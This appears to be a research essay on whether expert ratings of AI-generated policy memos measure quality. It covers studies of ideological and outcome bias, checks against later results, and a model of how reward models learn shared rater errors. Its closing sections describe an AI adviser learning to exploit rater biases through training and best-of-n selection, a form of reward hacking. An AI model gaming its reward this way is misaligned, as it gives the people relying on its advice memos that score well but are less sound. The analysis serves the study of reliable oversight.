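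Reviewers may also favour a result just because it is the kind journals usually publish. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises an experiment in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedics journals read one of two versions of a clinical trial report. The versions differed only in whether the trial found a difference between the treatments. Reviewers found more errors in the version that reported no difference. They also scored the methods higher in the version with a positive finding, although the methods were the same.

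These studies may exaggerate how strong the bias usually is. Discover Magazine reports on a later experiment with dummy submissions, in which the researchers registered their analysis in advance so that they couldn't choose it after seeing the data. According to the magazine, the few earlier studies with similar designs generally found larger effects than this one did.

### Experts on policy

Philip Tetlock's experiments are closer to strategic advice, because foreign-policy experts often argue about what would have happened under choices that nobody made. In a 1999 article and in *Expert Political Judgment*, he asked specialists to assess claims about how history could have gone differently, such as the claim that Soviet communism would have become milder if the Communist Party had removed Stalin early on. Their answers followed their politics. Conservatives, who tended to think the Soviet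 system was repressive by nature, were more likely than liberals to reject the claim about Stalin.

This alone doesn't prove bias, because a historian's politics and opinion of Stalin could both come from studying the evidence. *Tetlock and Counter-factual History*, an essay on his work, argues that people can justifiably be confident about some of these questions. For example, if Lenin had died in early 1917, his followers probably wouldn't have overthrown the Russian government, and the author knows of no other party that seriously considered a similar coup.

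Tetlock's other experiment is more convincing. He asked specialists to imagine that researchers had found new documents in the Soviet archives, and varied which view of Soviet history the documents supported. The specialists were more critical of the research when it contradicted their own view. The double standard was strongest among experts who explained most events with one big idea.

Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, tested 2,878 people at the World Bank and the UK's Department for International Development whose jobs include preparing advice for decision-makers. Each participant used a small table of numbers to choose which of two statements it supported. For some, the table showed whether a skin cream had cured a rash. For the rest, the same numbers showed whether the incomes of the poorest 40% had risen in districts that increased the minimum wage.

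The numbers were chosen so that a quick look would give the wrong answer. In an invented table of the same kind, poor people's incomes rise in 220 of the 300 districts that increase the minimum wage, and in 100 of the 120 that don't. The first count is much larger, but it is only 73% of the districts with the increase, compared with 83% of the others.

Participants answered correctly 65% of the time on the skin cream question and 45% on the minimum wage question, which is worse than guessing. Some of this gap could be because the minimum wage question described a more complicated study. But participants' mistakes were also related to their opinions, which they gave on a scale from wanting more equal incomes to wanting larger differences as an incentive to work. When the data showed that a higher minimum wage reduced poor people's incomes, those who most wanted equality were 6.3 percentage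 points less likely to answer correctly than those with neutral views. When the data showed the opposite, those who most wanted larger differences were 7.2 points less likely to be correct. Opinions about equality made no difference to answers on the skin cream question.

These effects are modest but worrying, because the question had a right answer and the table contained everything needed to find it. Economists were more accurate than other staff on both topics, but the minimum wage question reduced their accuracy about as much as everyone else's. One weakness is that Banuri and colleagues asked for opinions near the end of the survey, after participants had seen the data. Developers can avoid this problem by asking raters for their views beforehand.

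### The name on an argument

Experts' ratings may also depend on who made an argument. Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who said or what said?*, asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries how far they agreed with 15 statements by prominent economists. Everyone read the same statements, but each appeared at random with a mainstream economist's name, a less mainstream economist's name, or no name. Replacing the mainstream name with a less mainstream one reduced average agreement by 0.26 points on a five-point scale, and removing the name reduced it by 0.41. Yet 82% of the participants said afterwards that people should reject an argument only on its substance.

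A reader might reasonably trust a statement more if its author is usually right. Javdani and Chang reply that, if this explained the results, the less mainstream names would have reduced agreement about equally across the political spectrum. But agreement fell by 0.05 standard deviations among economists on the far left and 0.36 among those on the far right. Most of the less mainstream authors were to the left of the mainstream ones, so agreement fell most among the participants furthest from them politically. This reply isn't decisive, because economists on the right may have had well-thought-out reasons for distrusting these authors. The effect of removing the names is also hard to interpret, because participants who saw no names had been told that they were judging only the content, which may have made them more critical.

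The study measured agreement with short statements, which differs from judging the quality of an argument. But a developer can easily act on the result by hiding who wrote each memo, and could also replace any famous name in the memo with the person's role. "A former head of a safety agency estimates a delay of six months" may be useful evidence, but naming that person could lead raters to score the memo on the person's politics.

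### New ideas and familiar arguments

Raters might mark down a memo with an unfamiliar conclusion because they disagree with it or because they have never considered it. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned evaluators to research proposals in a grant competition at a leading research university, which gave 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Highly novel proposals got lower scores.

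Evaluators also gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own fields. They may see more faults in familiar work or hold it to a higher standard. An AI policy specialist could similarly judge memos about release approval more harshly than a generalist would, yet still prefer the ones that recommend it. The study can't establish that the novel proposals deserved better scores, because risky ideas may well fail more often. But a consistent penalty for novelty would make an AI adviser worse.

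Familiarity with an argument may also make people find it more or less convincing. In *Trust Me, I Can Convince You*, Greschner, Weber and Klinger (2026) collected 4,000 judgments of arguments from people who were role-playing, along with their emotions and how they saw each argument. Familiarity was important to how convincing they found an argument. In *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, Masnick and Zimmerman had 94 people predict a study's result before reading about it. Participants rated the study's methods more highly if their prediction came true. Neither study's participants were described as experts. PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* reports a similar difficulty among people judging political arguments. This work supports the idea that familiarity matters to readers in general, but provides little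 evidence about how much expertise changes that.

A familiar argument can support an unfamiliar conclusion. Opponents of release approval have often heard that nobody can recall a downloaded model, but they still don't accept that the law is needed. A developer that suspects raters reward well-known arguments can write two versions of each sound memo, one using a common argument and the other an equally good but rare one. LMCA's rubric pushes raters away from well-known arguments by giving little credit to points that are already "priced in".

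### Judges who set their values aside

The best evidence against a general bias comes from law. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) gave the same legal problems to 253 American state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. They also asked all participants about their values, for example whether society should be more equal and whether government should stop telling people how to live.

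In one problem, a police officer had shared confidential information with a family-counselling centre, and participants had to decide whether this broke a law against disclosure. The centre supported abortion rights in one version and opposed abortion in the other, which made no difference to the legal question. Kahan and colleagues compared members of the public with opposing values. When the centre supported abortion rights, 52% of one group and 53% of the other found a violation. When it opposed abortion, their answers diverged, and 60% of those with egalitarian and individualist values found a violation.

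Neither the judges' answers nor the lawyers' depended on their values, but law students were almost as biased as the public. Legal knowledge alone therefore doesn't seem to be enough to prevent this bias. The researchers suggest that lawyers learn from long experience to notice the features of a case that matter legally. They compare this to how a strong chess player sees at once which positions are promising.

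However, the same judges split according to their values when asked about the risks of climate change and legalising marijuana. Their training seemed to protect only the kind of judgment it covered. For the memo, this suggests that a lawyer who dislikes release approval could still judge fairly whether the bill covers free downloads, but could be as partisan as anyone else about how dangerous those downloads are. AI policy specialists may lack comparable protection even in their own field, because they have no agreed method for deciding whether a law is worthwhile and seldom learn whether they were right.

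The experiment used only two legal problems, and the judges were volunteers who probably found the stakes low. But it was a large study of real professionals, and it rules out the simple view that experts can't separate reasoning from values. Cooper and colleagues' LMCA raters also separated the two in one case, agreeing on a critique's strength while disagreeing about its conclusion. A developer should therefore run the crossed test with several kinds of flaw. Lawyers might catch a legal misreading whichever side the memo takes, but overlook an exaggerated risk when it supports their own side.

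### When it is reasonable to doubt an unlikely conclusion

Koehler's sceptics could defend themselves by arguing that if telepathy doesn't exist, an experiment that seems to find it must reflect a mistake or a fluke, even if nobody can identify it. Likewise, if a memo's conclusion seems very unlikely, a rater who finds no error may reasonably suspect that they missed one. This kind of doubt, rather than bias, could explain some of the 0.9-point effect in the invented results.

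A simplified calculation shows how large the reasonable part can be. Let $c$ be the probability that a rater gives to a conclusion before reading the argument, and let $s$ be the chance that an argument for a true conclusion is sound. Assume that a sound argument never leads to a false conclusion, and that the rater notices a flawed argument's flaw with probability $d$. If the rater finds nothing wrong, the probability that the argument is sound is

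$$\frac{cs}{cs + (1-cs)(1-d)}.$$

With invented values of $s = 0.5$ and $d = 0.6$, a rater who began 90% confident in the conclusion should now think the argument 67% likely to be sound, while an equally careful rater who began 10% confident should think the same argument only 12% likely to be sound. Their earlier opinions matter only because they might have missed a flaw. If they were certain to notice any flaw ($d = 1$), both should be 100% confident that the argument is sound.

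The developer decides at random which memos will misdescribe the bill, so a memo's recommendation is no evidence about whether it contains the error. Raters therefore have no reason to let their view of release approval affect their answer to "Does the memo describe the bill's coverage correctly?" The developer should ask that question separately and compare the answers of raters who agree with the memo's recommendation with those of raters who disagree. Suppose 75% of raters catch the error when they disagree with the memo and 40% when they agree with it. Raters couldn't justify that gap by saying that they found one conclusion less likely.

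Such doubts might still explain why raters looked harder. A rater with an hour may sensibly use most of it on the memo that seems wrong, as Mahoney's reviewers perhaps did. Although this can be a good way to form one's own opinions, it produces bad labels because the errors in familiar memos don't lower their ratings. The developer can have raters check the same list of claims in every memo, so that the amount of checking no longer depends on the conclusion.

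The developer can also tell raters about the planted error after they have scored the memo, and ask them to score it again. If flawed memos with familiar conclusions still outscore flawed memos with unfamiliar ones by as much as before, the gap comes from something other than failure to notice the error, such as trust in the memo's other claims or sympathy for its recommendation.

The defence is hardest to answer for claims that nobody can check, such as the claim that competition pushes companies to release early. Raters who think a law is unnecessary may have good reasons to doubt this. But they should leave even reasonable doubts about the conclusion out of their score for the argument, because whoever uses the score may count those doubts twice. Suppose a rater and the legislator both start with odds of 4 to 1 against the bill, and the memo's argument should multiply the odds in its favour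 by 3. That makes the odds 4 to 3 against, or a 43% chance that the bill is the better choice. If the rater reports those final odds as the strength of the argument, and the legislator combines them with her own initial doubts, she gets 16 to 3 against, or 16%. Raters should therefore score how much the argument ought to change a reader's mind, and give their own opinion of the bill separately.

### Safeguards

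Mahoney suggested having reviewers judge a study's importance and methods before seeing its results. In his experiment, reviewers who saw no results gave the methodology a score between those of the other two groups, as expected if hiding the results removed their influence. But only 5 of these 14 reviewers noticed the typing error. Several complained about reviewing half an article, and one wrote that only a particular result would make the study worth publishing. Hiding the conclusion can therefore make raters more even-handed, but it doesn't necessarily make them more careful.

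Policy memos are harder to divide because the arguments usually reveal the recommendation. A rater who reads that nobody can recall a model once it has been downloaded will guess what the memo recommends. The developer can still have raters score some parts, such as the description of the bill or the method for estimating the delay, before they read the whole memo and score those parts again. If a rater lowers their score for the method after learning the recommendation, the developer should ask what new fault they found.

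Mixed panels can cancel the bias even if no individual rater becomes fairer. The table shows each memo's average score under three panels, using the invented scores from the crossed test.

| Supporters of the bill on the panel | Sound memo for the bill | Flawed memo for the bill | Sound memo against the bill | Flawed memo against the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.20 | 3.60 | 3.40 | 2.60 |
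| 80% | 4.04 | 3.40 | 3.56 | 2.80 |
| 50% | 3.80 | 3.10 | 3.80 | 3.10 |

If all the raters support the bill, the flawed memo for it scores higher than the sound memo against it. One opponent in every five raters is enough to put the sound memo ahead, and with equal numbers of supporters and opponents, a memo's recommendation doesn't affect its average score. If opponents are hard to find, the developer can average each side's scores separately and then take the mean of the two averages, though each opponent's errors will then count for more.

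The two sides' biases cancel completely only if they are equally strong. If supporters add 0.9 points to memos whose conclusion they share and opponents add 0.5, a balanced panel's average still favours memos for the bill by 0.2 points. Balancing the panel also doesn't correct an error that both sides share, or a bias against a proposal that neither side likes, such as replacing approval with compulsory insurance.

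Some evidence suggests that mixing people with different views also changes how each of them judges. Banuri and colleagues cite research by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who found that judges voted along more ideological lines when they sat with like-minded colleagues than on mixed panels. This suggests that the professional training in Kahan's experiment may not fully protect judges from ideological bias in real cases. In a follow-up, Banuri and colleagues had 81 government economists answer the questions alone in the morning and in pairs in the afternoon. Accuracy on the minimum wage question rose by 12%, but practice may explain some of the gain because the economists had already answered the question once. The pairs were formed at random, so the result doesn't show whether pairing people with opposing views works better.

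Raters can also ask themselves whether they would accept the same method if it had given the opposite result. For example, if a memo cites two past accidents to show that companies can't be trusted, a supporter of the bill who accepts that argument should ask whether two successful releases would show that they can. In 1984 the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested a similar instruction on students who were evaluating research about the death penalty. It reduced the students' bias, but telling them to be objective did not. The economists in Javdani and Chang's study already believed in judging arguments on their substance, so a general reminder would probably do little for experts either. We don't know whether the more specific question helps experts who rate policy advice.

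A developer could easily check this by giving the question to half the raters in a crossed test and seeing whether the 0.9-point effect shrinks while the 0.7-point effect stays the same. If both shrink, the question has only made raters more reluctant to use the whole scale.

The same comparison would help in choosing between subject experts and superforecasters. If superforecasters had a conclusion effect of 0.3 and a reasoning effect of 0.2 (invented figures), they would still prefer a flawed memo with a familiar conclusion to a sound memo with an unfamiliar one, despite being much less partisan than the experts. Testing superforecasters with and without the experts' notes on factual errors would show whether the notes correct this preference.

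## Checking ratings against later results

A crossed test can show whether raters notice the same flaw on both sides of a question, but not whether following the advice they prefer leads to better results. To find that out, a developer has to compare the ratings with later results. Nobody can do this for a full recommendation on release approval. Researchers have done it for AI experiments and new products, where results arrive within weeks or months, and the experts mostly predicted the results poorly.

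### Research ideas before and after the work

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers who work on language models to propose one project each. They also had an AI model write proposals on the same topics, and used a model to put every proposal into the same style. 79 researchers rated the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who or what had written them. The AI's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the researchers' ideas.

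The reviewers agreed only slightly more often than chance. When half of them picked the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but only weakly with feasibility (0.10). Reviewers apparently rewarded ideas that would matter if they worked, and paid little attention to whether anyone could carry them out.

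In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang paid 43 researchers to carry out one idea each, assigned at random within the researcher's preferred topics. Of these ideas, 19 came from people and 24 from the AI. The researchers could change details such as the test data but not the method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote short papers, which 58 reviewers rated blind.

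| Average score | Researchers' ideas, before | After | AI's ideas, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI's ideas were rated higher at first but ended with lower scores. With so few projects, the final difference could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain how much more the AI's scores fell. Anyone who had used the first ratings to choose between the two sources would have picked the AI and got no better results.

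The ratings were no better at identifying the good ideas within each group. Overall scores before and after the work had a correlation of −0.09 for the AI's ideas and 0.16 for the researchers'. For excitement about the AI's ideas, the correlation was −0.32, so ideas rated more exciting beforehand tended to be rated less exciting afterwards. These figures are imprecise, with a 95% interval for the −0.09 of about −0.48 to 0.32. Random error in both sets of ratings also pulls any correlation towards zero. The ratings may therefore have had some value that the study was too small to detect.

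Reviewers' comments help explain the drop. Before the experiments were run, reviewers often assumed that the method would succeed, and one wrote that the score depended entirely on the results. Afterwards they could see weak results, missing comparisons and heavy computing needs. Six of the AI's proposals had also promised evaluations by people, which the researchers replaced with cheaper automatic ones. When Si and colleagues left these six out, scores for the AI's ideas still fell much more than scores for people's ideas.

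Raters of policy memos could easily make the same mistake. The release-approval memo proposes an agency with its own testers, and a rater who assumes the agency will exist will score the bill as if it had already worked. Before raters score the recommendation, a developer can ask them how likely each step is to happen.

### Predicting which idea wins

The scores given after the experiments were finished were still experts' opinions. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) used measured results instead in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of competing methods from published papers, such as two ways of getting around a model's safeguards, and asked which had performed better on most of the paper's tests. Groups of five experts judged 45 difficult pairs in their own areas. The majority answer was right for 22 pairs (48.9%), about what guessing would give.

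The experts' answers matched the majority of their group 75.1% of the time. Wen and colleagues compare this to the consistency of conference reviewers, but each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, which raises the match rate. Five people flipping coins would match their majority about 69% of the time, so these experts agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance.

The results were at least partly predictable. Wen and colleagues trained an AI model, GPT-4.1, on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs rather than on opinions, and let it search older papers. It was right on 29 of the 45 pairs, or 64.4%, and on 77% of a larger set of 1,585. It also did well on pairs where the more mathematically complex method lost, pairs that the experts often got wrong. On 33 comparisons based on unpublished projects from the ideation study, it was right 21 times. Someone guessing would do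 at least that well about 8% of the time, so this result is only suggestive. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach to 11,488 pairs, labelled by results on public leaderboards.

Developers can also leave ratings out, as in Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal*, which scores AI models by the measured results of the experiments they design. The TASTE labels record which proposals researchers preferred. Carrying out the proposals would test those labels, but the 92 pairs involve 50 proposals for four-month projects, or almost 17 years of work with one researcher on each. TasteVal avoids this problem because its tasks give quick, clear feedback, which policy advice doesn't.

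### Predicting which venture raises more money

Business strategy provides a test somewhat closer to policy. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) used 30 technology projects that were raising money on Kickstarter, a website where the public funds new products. They recorded all predictions before the fundraising closed, so the outcomes could not have been available to people or models. People and models were given the same 500-word summaries, which left out the product's name and the amount raised so far. A group of 346 managers compared projects in pairs, and three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 on camera without digital help.

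| Forecaster | Correlation with the final ranking | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best AI model | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| All the managers combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% |

With 30 projects, chance alone could explain a correlation below about 0.31. The investors had similar backgrounds, and nobody could have told beforehand which of them to trust. A developer hiring policy experts is usually in the same position. The gap between Gemini and the best investor could be luck (p = 0.063). The investors were also students or recent graduates, so the study is weak evidence about people with decades of experience.

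The researchers also explain why agreement with experts can't replace results. An earlier study found a correlation of about 0.5 between AI and venture capitalists' ratings of start-ups, but both sets of ratings could have reflected the same biases. The Kickstarter test avoids this problem by using the money each product raised, although that is a narrow measure of success. Ranking projects is also closer to forecasting than to grading a written argument.

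### When the result is another expert opinion

Some studies check ratings against where papers were published. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, turned 120 published management articles into short pitches that contained only the question and the theory. Then 48 editors and editorial board members of management journals guessed which of four journal tiers had published each article. Individually, they were right 36.2% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Excluding 31 pitches with tied votes, the majority vote was right 41.6% of the time. Seniority did not predict accuracy, and neither did confidence or familiarity with the topic.

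A small AI model trained on 4,479 other pitches and their journals reached 59.2%. It had learned which ideas prestigious journals publish, and this may differ from which ideas are good. Gong and colleagues had experts sort the journals into tiers, and the journals' reviewers chose the articles. Those reviewers also saw the methods and results, so an editor whose rating of a pitch didn't match the journal's tier may still have judged the idea correctly. Another model, trained on articles from 2015 to 2020, put about 50% too many pitches in the top tier. Gong and colleagues think the journals had become more selective since then. If so, the tier counted as correct for a pitch depends partly on how many articles journals accept.

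*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared proposals that AI models wrote from the literature up to 2025 with papers that researchers published in 2026. The proposals covered 18% as much of those papers' content as other 2026 papers did. A proposal that nobody pursued might still be an overlooked opportunity, so the study also had experts review the proposals without knowing their source. The experts gave the lowest scores to proposals that matched no 2026 paper. This is some evidence that those proposals were weak, but the reviewers may share the preferences of the field that passed them over.

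For policy advice, the equivalent "results" would be that the legislature passed the bill, other countries copied it, or think tanks cited the memo. A rater whose scores predict these things knows what the profession accepts. If the worry is that experts reward familiar conclusions, this check would mistake that bias for accuracy.

### Scoring the forecasts in a memo

The most practical way to check policy advice is to have each memo include forecasts, each with a date, a probability and an agreed way to decide whether it came true. The release-approval memo could include the three forecasts below, all for the first two years after the law takes effect. The probabilities and results are invented, and the last column gives Brier scores, where lower is better.

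| If the bill becomes law | What settles it | Probability | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agency will employ at least 50 full-time testers at the end of the two years | The agency's annual report | 70% | False: it has 42 | 0.49 |
| The agency will decide at least half of complete applications within 90 days | The agency's public records | 60% | True | 0.16 |
| No company will release as a free download, without approval, a model that it would need approval to sell | Three lawyers named in advance | 90% | False: one does | 0.81 |

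The average is 0.49, much worse than the 0.25 that forecasting 50% each time would have scored. The third forecast is wrong because the memo contains an error about which models the bill covers. The four specialists who gave the memo a 5 missed that error, which an event has now exposed.

A single memo's forecasts can fail through bad luck, so a developer would compare ratings with forecast scores across many bills. All memos about a bill should include forecasts on the same questions, because otherwise a memo could score well with only obvious predictions. The probabilities should be hidden from raters, who might otherwise just reward the ones they agreed with. The developer wants to know whether memos with better arguments also have more accurate forecasts. The same data would show whether superforecasters, who are accurate in their own forecasts, are also good at rating other people's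 arguments.

Developers don't always have to wait two years for results. About 23% of the questions in *evaluating strategic reasoning in forecasting agents* concern regulatory and policy actions whose outcomes are already known. These questions are a fair test of an AI model if its training data ends before the events and its search tool returns only older pages. One newer model, Opus 4.7, had to be excluded because it had already been exposed to some of the answers. Human raters can't forget outcomes they already know, but few will know what happened to, for example, a licensing bill in a small foreign country eight years ago.

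Even perfect forecasts would leave much of the recommendation unchecked. All three forecasts assume that the bill passes, so nobody can score them if it fails. The memo could include forecasts for the bill failing, but the difference between the two sets would not measure the law's effect. For example, a legislature is more likely to pass the bill after a serious accident, and the danger that caused that accident may cause another. A correct forecast could therefore show more accidents if the bill passes than if it fails, even though the law prevents some. The legislator also has to decide how much delay to accept for more safety, which no event can settle.

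### Running the other choice in a simulation

A developer can run both choices in a simulated world. IARPA, the US intelligence research agency that ran the tournament behind the Good Judgment Project, used this idea in a programme described in *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*. The programme studied counterfactual forecasts, which are statements about what would have happened in different circumstances. Nobody can rerun real history to check such forecasts, so IARPA had hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations and used their predictions to evaluate methods for making them. The programme tested forecasting, not the grading of advice, so a developer can borrow its design but can't use it as evidence about raters.

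*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), a newer system, could supply the simulated world. It uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations over many turns. Forecasters read a report on the current state of a game and answer questions about its future. The program then continues the game, and the researchers score the answers against what happened.

To test raters, a developer could pause a game and write two memos, one advising a player to form an alliance and the other to build up an army. Experts would rate both memos. The program would then play on from that point 1,000 times with each choice. Suppose the player wins 55% of the games after forming the alliance and 45% after building the army. The standard error of that 10-point difference is about 2.2 points, so the alliance was almost certainly the better choice. Repeating this with many games would show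 how often raters prefer the better advice, and whether a confident style misleads them.

However, a game has fixed rules, no lobbyists and no courts, so a lawyer's knowledge of how definitions leave gaps would be useless in it. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde make a related criticism of business simulations, which test people against known payoffs rather than real uncertainty. Good results in a game would therefore be weak evidence that someone can grade a memo about a real law. Poor results would be more useful if they came from something that had little to do with the game, such as a habit of rewarding confident memos.

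### Comparing ratings with reviews of past decisions

Official inquiries and audit offices often examine old decisions and can establish facts such as how long an agency took to hire its staff or which companies avoided a rule. A developer could collect memos written before one of these decisions, have experts rate them, and check whether the highly rated memos fit the later findings better.

Later results are much less reliable for judging whether another choice would have been better. IARPA gives the example of a review concluding that analysts would have avoided a failure if they had double-checked their assumptions. That conclusion is a counterfactual forecast, and usually nobody tests such forecasts.

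Reviewers also know how a decision turned out, which can skew their ratings of the thinking behind it, an effect called *outcome bias*. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, along with the outcomes. The students knew they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had. They still rated the thinking as better when the outcome was good, even though those who were asked said outcomes shouldn't count. For gambles, they also rated the thinking as better when the rejected option turned out badly.

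Outcome bias matters because a good decision can end badly. If the release-approval law cut the chance of a serious accident from 10% to 5%, an accident would still happen in one case out of twenty, and an inquiry would probably blame the people who had recommended relying on the agency. To limit this bias, a developer can ask new reviewers to judge the decision from documents of the time, before they learn what happened. This gives the developer a second expert opinion that is independent of the original ratings, but it no longer checks those ratings against results.

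### How many results a check needs

A small number of results can't show whether ratings work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation $r$ between ratings and results, at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\operatorname{arctanh}(r)}\right)^2 + 3$$

resolved cases. For $r = 0.3$ this is 85. With 43 cases, the number of projects in the ideation–execution study, the chance of detecting such a correlation is only about half.

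Rating errors increase the number further because they weaken the correlation the developer observes. The table assumes a correlation of 0.3 between the results and the average rating from an unlimited panel. It also assumes that one rater has a reliability of 0.30, the invented figure used earlier.

| Raters per memo | Correlation to expect | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0.30 | 85 |
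| 4 | 0.24 | 136 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 289 |

Luck has a similar effect. Suppose good advice succeeds 60% of the time and bad advice 40% (also invented figures), with equal numbers of each. Even if a rater always recognised good advice, their scores would have a correlation of only 0.2 with success, and confirming that correlation would take 194 cases.

The cases must also be separate. Ten memos about the same bill, or ten forecasts about the same agency, depend on many of the same events and may count for little more than one case. A developer would therefore need about 85 different decisions. That is expensive if someone has to produce the results. Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, so 85 projects as long as theirs would cost about $226,000 before computing and reviews. Old bills with known outcomes cost less because someone only has to look up the results.

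### The argument for making strategy verifiable

In a 2026 debate with colleagues in *Strategy Science*, Felipe Csaszar argued that AI can do strategy if researchers make strategy verifiable. A chess program improves because it learns whether it won, he wrote, but strategy has no comparable signal. He proposed three kinds of measure. First, AI systems would predict events such as how a share price responds to a merger or whether a product launch succeeds. Second, experts would compare AI strategies with human ones for novelty, feasibility and expected value. Third, a set of tests would measure abilities such as causal reasoning.

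Only the prediction tasks would compare advice with results. If experts compared strategies, they would again be judging plans that nobody has tried. Csaszar cites a study in which experienced investors rated business plans written by AI above those that entrepreneurs had submitted to a start-up programme. Reviewers in Si and colleagues' study also preferred the AI's ideas at first, but no longer did after people had carried the ideas out.

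Teppo Felin replied that AI can't do strategy at all, because it learns from the past while strategy requires new theories about the future. He argues that a language model trained on everything written by 1633 would have called Galileo's theory wrong. Gemini put 79% of the Kickstarter pairs in the right order, so his claim that such models provide no useful information about the future is too strong. But training on past results can also bias a model toward familiar conclusions. Felin cites a study of venture capitalists who, after adopting AI tools, invested more in companies resembling past successes and less in the unusual ones that sometimes become huge. In another study he cites, disagreement among judges was the best predictor of a start-up's success. If policy advice were similar, a developer who kept only the memos on which experts agree would discard some of the best ones.

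Jessica Hullman accepts that AI could learn to make routine decisions, such as those about marketing campaigns, from records of what worked. For larger and more original decisions, she writes, "it's not clear what gold standard labeled data should look like." Mari Sako adds that strategists must first decide which problem to solve. For example, the legislator's real problem might be that nobody is liable for accidents, in which case accurate forecasts about the approval agency would be about the wrong problem.

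Karim Lakhani proposes competitions in which people, AI systems and mixed teams work on the same strategic problems and researchers measure the outcomes. He would also compare AI with real experts rather than perfect ones. In a study from his laboratory, experienced dentists missed about half of the cavities. Simulations would suit such competitions, but the skills they reward may not carry over to legislation.

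Csaszar himself would limit what AI decides. He wants to use it where people can verify outcomes and get feedback quickly, and to keep human oversight where the stakes are high and feedback is weak. The vote on release approval is clearly the second kind.

James Evans doubts that AI should give a single recommendation. In his group's experiments, people who received one credible AI answer felt confident but were poor at telling true information from false. They did better when two AI systems argued on either side of their initial view. The legislator might therefore commission one memo supporting the bill and one opposing it. Raters would then judge how well each memo answers the other, and pointing out an error about free downloads would strengthen the opposing memo.

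## Training a model on the ratings

Developers seldom have results to check ratings against, so they usually have to train on the ratings as they are. Random errors in the ratings mostly cancel out over many memos, but a reward model learns systematic errors, and the adviser then learns to exploit them.

### What a reward model learns from mistaken ratings

As before, write each rating $x$ as the memo's real quality $q$, plus an error $b$ that the raters share, plus an individual error $e$. With enough memos, the reward model that fits the ratings best predicts

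$$E[x \mid \text{text}] = E[q \mid \text{text}] + E[b \mid \text{text}].$$

Training averages out the individual errors, because their mean is zero for any memo, but the model learns the shared error because it can be predicted from the text. If raters add 0.9 points to every memo that recommends the release-approval bill, the best-fitting reward model also adds 0.9 points, and more ratings only bring the model closer to adding exactly 0.9.

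One rater's quirks can cause random or systematic error. If twenty raters divide the memos at random, one rater's fondness for historical examples is mostly noise, but if that rater scores every memo, the reward model can learn to favour historical examples. LMCA carries the same risk because Emery Cooper is its main rater.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) tested the effect of random error. The study used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its preferences. Each small model then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to a question. The largest improvement from this selection, as judged by the large model, grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of preferences used in training. The pattern held even when random error reversed 33.6% of the preferences, though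 the fit was slightly looser.

If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 1,000 comparisons to 10,000 increases it by only about 15%. The labels had no systematic error, because the model that supplied them also defined quality. The experiment is therefore reassuring about raters' careless mistakes, but not about a preference for familiar conclusions that raters share.

### Picking the best of 16 memos

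Suppose the adviser writes 16 memos about the bill and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Training has a similar effect, since it makes high-scoring memos more likely. If soundness follows a bell curve and the score measures only soundness, the chosen memo will on average be 1.77 standard deviations sounder than a typical one.

Now suppose the score gives equal weight to soundness and to the familiarity of the memo's conclusions, and that the two are unrelated. Their sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the winning score is $1.77 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 2.50$ above average. Each part contributes half of that, so the chosen memo is 1.25 standard deviations sounder than average and 1.25 more familiar.

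The table shows the expected soundness of the chosen memo when the score is an average over several raters and each rater's random error has the same variance as soundness. Adding more raters can't raise the expected soundness above 1.25.

| What affects the score | 1 rater | 4 raters | 10 raters | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness and random error | 1.25 | 1.58 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
| Soundness, familiarity and random error | 1.02 | 1.18 | 1.22 | 1.25 |

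In the second row, the memo's familiarity and soundness rise by the same amount, so adding raters also makes the choice more conventional. Choosing from 1,000 memos instead of 16 would raise both to 2.29. If sound memos about this bill tended to reach unfamiliar conclusions, with a correlation of −0.5, choosing the best of 16 would raise each by only 0.88.

With a balanced panel of equally biased supporters and opponents, the limit returns to 1.77.

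### A judge trained on LMCA's ratings

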